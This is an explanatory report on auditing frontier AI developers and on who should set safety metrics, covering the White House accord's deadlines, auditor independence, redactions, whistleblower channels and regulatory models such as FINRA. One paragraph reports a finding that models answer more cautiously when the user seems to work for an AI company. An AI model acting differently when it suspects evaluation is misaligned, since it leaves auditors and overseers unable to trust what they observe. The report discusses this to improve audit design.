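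OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. A competitor has the necessary expertise and a motive to find faults, but it also has a reason to be lenient while the other company is testing its models in return. Such an exchange therefore can't replace an independent audit.

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, partly to verify any agreed slowdown in development. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic then chose the consultancy Accenture for the role, according to an Engadget report discussed by the blogger claudenews in *Accenture as an AI referee?* (2026). The two companies planned to spend at least $1 billion over five years, but had not yet settled the evaluators'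 scope, access or reporting procedure.

Even evaluators with good access may not see a model's usual behaviour. In August 2026, Transluce reported that models adapt their answers to who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should therefore sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of having detected an audit. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, objected that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need to sample ordinary use and run their own tests.

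### The White House accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could make outside audits much more common. When six companies signed it in September 2026, it had no dates. The companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force in December, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
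|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that the company is keeping to the accord |

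The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The December statement, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing models rather than checking controls. Neither the accord's four layers of control nor the list of deadlines specifies who qualifies as an auditor, how much access the auditor gets, what level of assurance it must provide or whether its conclusions will be published.

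The deadlines create another difficulty, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If each company then writes its own standards, six favourable audits could each confirm something different. The board committee is due to meet only 31 days after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Since an AAL-2 audit takes months, a company that hires at the last moment could give its board little more than early findings from an AAL-1 audit.

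People who sell audits have criticised these gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both critics would benefit if such rules favoured established firms, but their concern is reasonable because a developer that needs an auditor quickly may prefer a cheap one that asks few questions. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body, modelled on the one for American financial auditors, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

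### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Most auditors are paid by the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors getting most of their revenue from a few large clients. The risk may be greater in AI, where there are few frontier developers and losing one as a client could ruin a specialist auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting auditors' dependence on any one client and, from AAL-3 upwards, having someone other than the developer pay.

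A developer that chooses its own auditor can also look for a lenient one or decline to invite a critical one back. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks each developer to admit several evaluation organisations. The evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, receive no payment that depends on their findings and keep their funding even if the findings are unflattering. Any consulting work that Accenture did for Anthropic would therefore need close scrutiny.

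The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for outside evaluators, as an example of suitable terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps. Its check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it can't stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and starts a group that evaluates the company. She then offers him a job there at four times his salary. The example identifies conflicts that a better standard could require evaluators to disclose or avoid, though it doesn't show that any real evaluator has behaved this way.

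Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work inside a company and join staff for drinks on Fridays find it harder to criticise them, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called placing auditors inside companies a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files are no use to someone who doesn't know where to look. Regularly replacing the auditors might limit friendships with staff, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

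Evaluators also need to be free to publish. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from their findings, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo objects to letting the company decide what to remove, and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions for a limited time and only for specific reasons, such as privacy and public safety. An auditor could state publicly how much the company removed and whether the omissions change the conclusion.

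### Confidential evidence and scarce auditors

Auditors need to see material that could help a thief or a competitor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, and that only some of the team see the most sensitive material. Software can also let outsiders run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models not in commercial use. The developer's board would receive the full audit report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary.

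Audits would let raters compare facts that developers can't publish. For example, an auditor could confirm that a developer's security measures met a defined standard without revealing them. For each item in the common core, a scorecard could state who checked it, when, and at what level of assurance, or mark it "unchecked". Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors can.

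Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder than protecting secrets. Chiodo argues that an audit team can't check the work of any role on the development team unless it has someone to match that role. Accountants know how to gather evidence and remain independent but seldom know how to test a model for biological risks. Many AI evaluators can run such tests but are weaker at gathering evidence and remaining independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that a lead auditor bring in specialists from several organisations. Six large companies are now trying to find auditors by the same date, and Illinois's audit requirement will add to the demand in 2028.

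Accepting weak audits until the shortage eases may be worse than admitting that a claim is unchecked, because an auditor's name gives readers confidence in the claim. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

### Staff who report problems

Employees can expose problems that auditors miss. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and may never hear of a secret training run that the company's own engineers carried out. Brundage and colleagues therefore include protected channels for whistleblowers among the safeguards for the highest levels of assurance. At AAL-4, they would add rewards for staff who reveal stolen models or computing power the company hasn't accounted for.

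Staff will use these channels only if they trust them. The Future of Life Institute has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees seem able to raise concerns safely. The third indicator matters because staff can face pressure to stay silent even when the policy is good, as the institute found at Meta. Reviewers told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy.

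Whistleblowers can be mistaken, and one employee may see only part of a decision, so their reports work best as leads for an auditor or regulator to investigate. The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, since a company with none may have no problems or may have employees who are afraid to report them. A scorecard could instead record whether staff can contact the outside auditor without going through management, and whether the company makes departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. An auditor could check for such agreements by reading the contracts.

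## Who should set the metrics

Auditors can confirm that a developer's figures are accurate, but somebody first has to decide which figures developers report and how to define them, and somebody has to judge whether the results are good. Developers, governments, standards bodies and non-profit groups already do some of this work, and in 2026 several people proposed a new body modelled on financial regulation. The candidates have very different strengths. These are rough judgements:

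| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Access to information | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own bodies | High | Low | Low | Fast | High for members' models | Over members only |
| Governments and their institutes | Uneven | High from developers, low from politics | High at home | Slow to legislate, faster to test | High where a law or agreement grants it | High |
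| Formal standards bodies | Uneven | Medium | High across borders | Slow | Low | None unless a law adopts the standard |
| Non-profit and academic raters | High | High from developers, lower from donors | Low | Fast | Low | Reputation only |
| Private board under public oversight | High if it pays well | Medium | Medium | Medium | Depends on the law | Borrowed from government |

### Developers' own bodies

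Developers know their models best and can replace a test within weeks if it becomes too easy. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 partly to share this knowledge. The forum has analysed what safety frameworks have in common but has not scored them, as Stelling and colleagues note.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a body with more authority, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.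 It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, according to 李's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. That could give raters the shared definitions they lack, but in September the companies were still discussing who would lead the authority, and its enforcement powers were unclear.

The main objection is that these companies would be writing rules for their competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere came last in SaferAI's assessment, so Gomez has a commercial reason to dislike standards written by companies that scored higher. But the concern is reasonable, because companies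 that keep their model weights secret could, for example, require developers to protect their weights to get a good result, which no developer of open-weight models could do.

A self-regulator can reduce this risk by giving outsiders control of its board. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry. But critics worry that public members can develop conflicts of their own, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, Steele (2026) argues that financial history suggests self-regulators are useful for limited tasks but are no substitute for public oversight. For safety metrics, a suitable limited task would be drafting tests and technical definitions for another body to approve.

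### Governments and their institutes

Governments can make developers comply in a way that no scorecard can. In June 2026 the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the government then worked with the company on security before making the models available again.

Government institutes can also see models that raters can't. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, made in 2024 and since updated, according to RTTNews. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes figures on trends across models, and the EU AI Office can demand documents by law.

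Very little of this work has produced figures that the public can use to compare developers. After the White House kept its evaluation framework private, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy makes sense for test questions about making a pathogen, but the government could still publish how it defines a test, a threshold or a serious incident.

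Governments may also lack the staff to do this well. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards. Politics is another problem, because an administration that controls the metric could soften it for an ally or tighten it for a critic. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House.

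Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block model releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Aviation shows that a public agency can oversee a technical industry, but also that it can come to depend on the companies it oversees. The FAA delegated much of the safety certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months.

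Another American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. A common scale would help raters a great deal, but AI regulators would have to rely on capability tests whose results are still hard to compare, whereas nuclear regulators can weigh radioactive material.

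### Formal standards bodies

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write their AI standards jointly, with delegations from the United States, China and many European countries. This makes them better placed than any other candidate to agree on definitions that all these countries would accept.

So far, ISO and IEC standards cover how companies manage AI more than how dangerous a model is. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out a management system for AI, and ISO/IEC 5338 covers an AI system's life cycle, as ISMS.online explains. An auditor can certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard doesn't specify how long outsiders should test a frontier model, so two certified developers could have very different practices.

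These bodies are also slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. These standards mainly cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, and the EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models until a suitable standard exists.

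The slow process at ISO and IEC matters less for definitions that seldom need to change. "Working day of access" and "outside tester" could keep the same definitions through several generations of models. A faster body could write the first definitions, and ISO and IEC could adopt them once developers and auditors had used them for a few years.

### Non-profit and academic raters

Non-profit and academic groups have produced most of the public comparisons of developers' commitments. They don't need a developer's permission to publish a bad grade, and they can respond to a new problem in their next edition. But nobody elected or appointed them, and some campaign on the issues they grade.

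The Future of Life Institute is the clearest example. In May 2026 its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). The institute also organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing that statement, so a company can improve its score by agreeing with the institute about policy.

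The institute's funding raises fewer doubts. Its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who does not run any of the companies it grades. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million in 2015, but it gave xAI a failing grade, which shows no sign of favourable treatment.

SaferAI has a different conflict, because it helped write G42's safety framework and then scored it. G42 came third overall with 24%, largely because of its 38% for governance, a score that only Anthropic beat. On the other three dimensions alone, it would have come fifth:

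```
Meta and Google DeepMind: 70 / 3 = 23.3
G42:                      (17 + 18 + 24) / 3 = 19.7
```

This doesn't show that SaferAI was lenient. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also works at SaferAI. A company that followed SaferAI's advice would probably do well on those criteria even with an impartial scorer. Because SaferAI published its reasons for every score, another group could rescore G42's framework to check the result.

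Commercial raters have conflicts of interest too. Artificial Analysis developed a list of AI risks with Nvidia, Microsoft and other partners, including the developers AI21 and Naver. Its safety index began with the harms these partners considered most worrying. Their knowledge probably made the list more useful to business customers, but some of the partners also make models that such an index could cover.

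### Lessons from credit and ESG ratings

In finance, conflicts of interest often depend on who pays. Bond issuers pay the main credit rating agencies to rate their bonds, so an agency that is too strict can lose business. Nguyen and colleagues note that this arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Earlier history also suggests that who pays affects ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970. Standard & Poor's still charged investors at that time and gave lower ratings on average. After it started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's.

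Investors pay for most ESG ratings, so raters are under less pressure to please the companies they rate. But some raters also sell consulting services, and might give a company a better rating to win its business (Halper, Shriver and Grieve, *ESG Ratings*). Investors' money also affects what raters measure, since many ESG ratings focus on risks to the company instead of the harm it does to others.

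Investors can compare ESG ratings and stop buying a poor one. A 2021 report cited by Halper and colleagues found that 20 of the 50 largest asset managers used data from four or more ESG raters, and 30 had built their own rating systems. Readers of free AI scorecards have less influence. A carelessly made scorecard may keep its funding as long as its donors like the message.

The EU regulates ESG raters but forbids public authorities to interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. Its regulation, which was adopted in 2024 and has applied since July 2026, requires raters operating in the EU to obtain authorisation or another form of approval, publish information about their methods and data sources, and manage conflicts of interest. A rating company can't also sell consulting services, although another company in the same group can.

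Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has taken a similar view. Halper and colleagues report that in 2022 it did not consider low correlation between ESG ratings harmful in itself, as long as raters were open about their methods and data and had sound governance. The EU regulation is too new for anyone to know whether such rules make ratings more reliable.

Similar rules for AI raters could require them to publish their funders, policy campaigns, consulting work and ties to the companies they grade. If SaferAI's help for G42 counted as consulting, SaferAI would have had to let someone else score G42's framework. The rules should be cheap to follow, because a small non-profit that can't afford a compliance department might otherwise stop publishing grades.

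### A private board under public oversight

Another model is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private organisation that writes the accounting rules for American companies and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 2002, listed companies have had to pay fees that fund the board, so none can punish it by withdrawing a donation. The board doesn't audit companies or advise anyone to buy their shares.

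A board like this could hire specialists at market salaries and update its rules faster than a legislature, but it would still face political pressure. In March 2009, members of Congress urged the accounting board to relax its rules on valuing banks' troubled assets, and the board did so about three weeks later. Publishing drafts, objections and the reasons for each change would make such pressure easier to see but would not prevent it.

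Most American proposals are modeled on FINRA, which does more than write rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry and overseen by the federal government in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so developers couldn't train their models to pass.

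This body would set the tests, run them and decide which models can be sold. These jobs are safer apart because a mistake in one affects the others. Nguyen and colleagues would separate safety specifications, testing infrastructure and evaluation from the start. They would let companies pay for shared testing tools, but not for work on defining "safe" and "tested". They also warn that access to every developer's unreleased models would make the body a major target for spies. A board that only wrote disclosure rules would not need that access.

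The Trump administration considered a FINRA-like regulator in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Stan reports that a draft executive order later failed to win enough support inside the administration. The SEC was a natural choice of overseer because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them (Fortune, 2026). But its expertise is in protecting investors, so it would need help judging a rule about biological risks.

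Giving a private body government power also raises constitutional questions. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI board would be less open to constitutional challenge if it only proposed disclosure rules and a public agency approved and enforced them.

Stock exchanges can impose reporting rules too. *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (Traders Magazine, 2026) describes the exchange's proposal for annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. Such rules could take effect sooner than a new law, but a developer could avoid them by staying private or listing its shares elsewhere.

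### Dividing the work

No candidate does well on all six criteria, which is a good reason to divide the work. A board would write disclosure rules, auditors would check developers' reports, and several raters would interpret the results. Berg, Jay and colleagues propose much the same division for ESG. Investment firms helped fund their research and would benefit from better data, but so would other users of ratings.

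They also found that, without compulsory disclosure, about 80% of the figures for companies' Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions from Trucost, a large data provider, were estimates made to fill gaps. Standard reports would let raters spend less effort estimating figures and more interpreting them.

This division would help with some of the problems in today's AI scorecards. Vague commitments caused many of the disagreements between Wang and colleagues' two scorers, and the board could supply clearer definitions. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it, but auditors could check the most important claims. Raters would still disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind has the better framework, because that depends partly on how much weight they give to safeguards, but readers could see that the disagreement was about priorities.

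The division would not stop developers from refusing to report. Better definitions alone would not have made xAI publish the missing model card for Grok 4. A government has to make the core disclosures compulsory and penalise developers that omit them.

Choosing what to disclose also involves judgement. If the board left internal use out of its rules, every rater would have less evidence about it. The board should therefore include outside researchers and people who represent the public, and raters should remain free to collect evidence beyond the official list.

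The small number of experts is a harder problem, because the same few people could end up writing the rules, advising developers and grading them. A simple rule would bar anyone from checking or rating a developer they have advised in the previous two years. This would sometimes leave a developer without a qualified rater, in which case the scorecard should leave the grade blank or show it with a prominent warning.

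This work also needs funding. A compulsory levy of 0.02% of revenue would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue $100,000 a year, and one with $50 billion in revenue $10 million. Nguyen and colleagues would not want this money to pay for the rules, so general taxation or independent foundations could fund the board. The levy could pay for audits and for grants to several raters, awarded by a panel that developers don't control. Grants should last several years and should not depend on the grades, or raters would have a new reason to please the panel.

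### The United States, the EU and China

The three jurisdictions could use the same definition without having a single regulator. Suppose outside testers spend 20 working days with a model. If officials in California, Brussels and Beijing all defined a working day of access the same way, the developer could report the same figure to each. Each jurisdiction could still ask for more, as countries have done with the ISSB's sustainability standards, and raters anywhere could argue about whether 20 days was enough.

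The United States and the EU could start soonest because California, New York, Illinois and the EU AI Office already collect much of the information in the common core. They could agree on a shared form and definitions without waiting for Congress to create a national body. They would also have to accept each other's auditors, or at least the same evidence, so that developers don't pay for two audits of the same facts.

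American leadership may make this harder. Axios reports that the heads of the leading American developers want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body decide international standards. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Giving other governments seats on the board that writes the definitions would be a modest way to meet that demand.

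Access to the American market gives foreign developers some reason to cooperate. Hassabis would apply the American tests to frontier models from any country, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety standards* points out that market access is the only reason he offers for foreign companies to submit to them. The incentive is weaker for a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights, since people in the United States can download the model even if the developer does no business there.

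China's government already receives security assessments from AI services, so it could require developers to complete a common form. It would be harder for outsiders to verify the answers. A Chinese auditor approved by the government might be competent, but foreign customers would struggle to tell whether it was independent, and Chinese customers could have the same problem with an American auditor chosen under a White House accord. Joint audit teams would help if the governments allowed them, but neither government is likely to want the other's experts inside a company that holds sensitive models.

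Raters such as Artificial Analysis can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, and other groups could repeat the tests. This would make some of the models' behaviour comparable across borders even without any agreement between governments. The tests would not show whether DeepSeek or Alibaba assessed a model before staff began using it, or how well either company protects the models it hasn't released.
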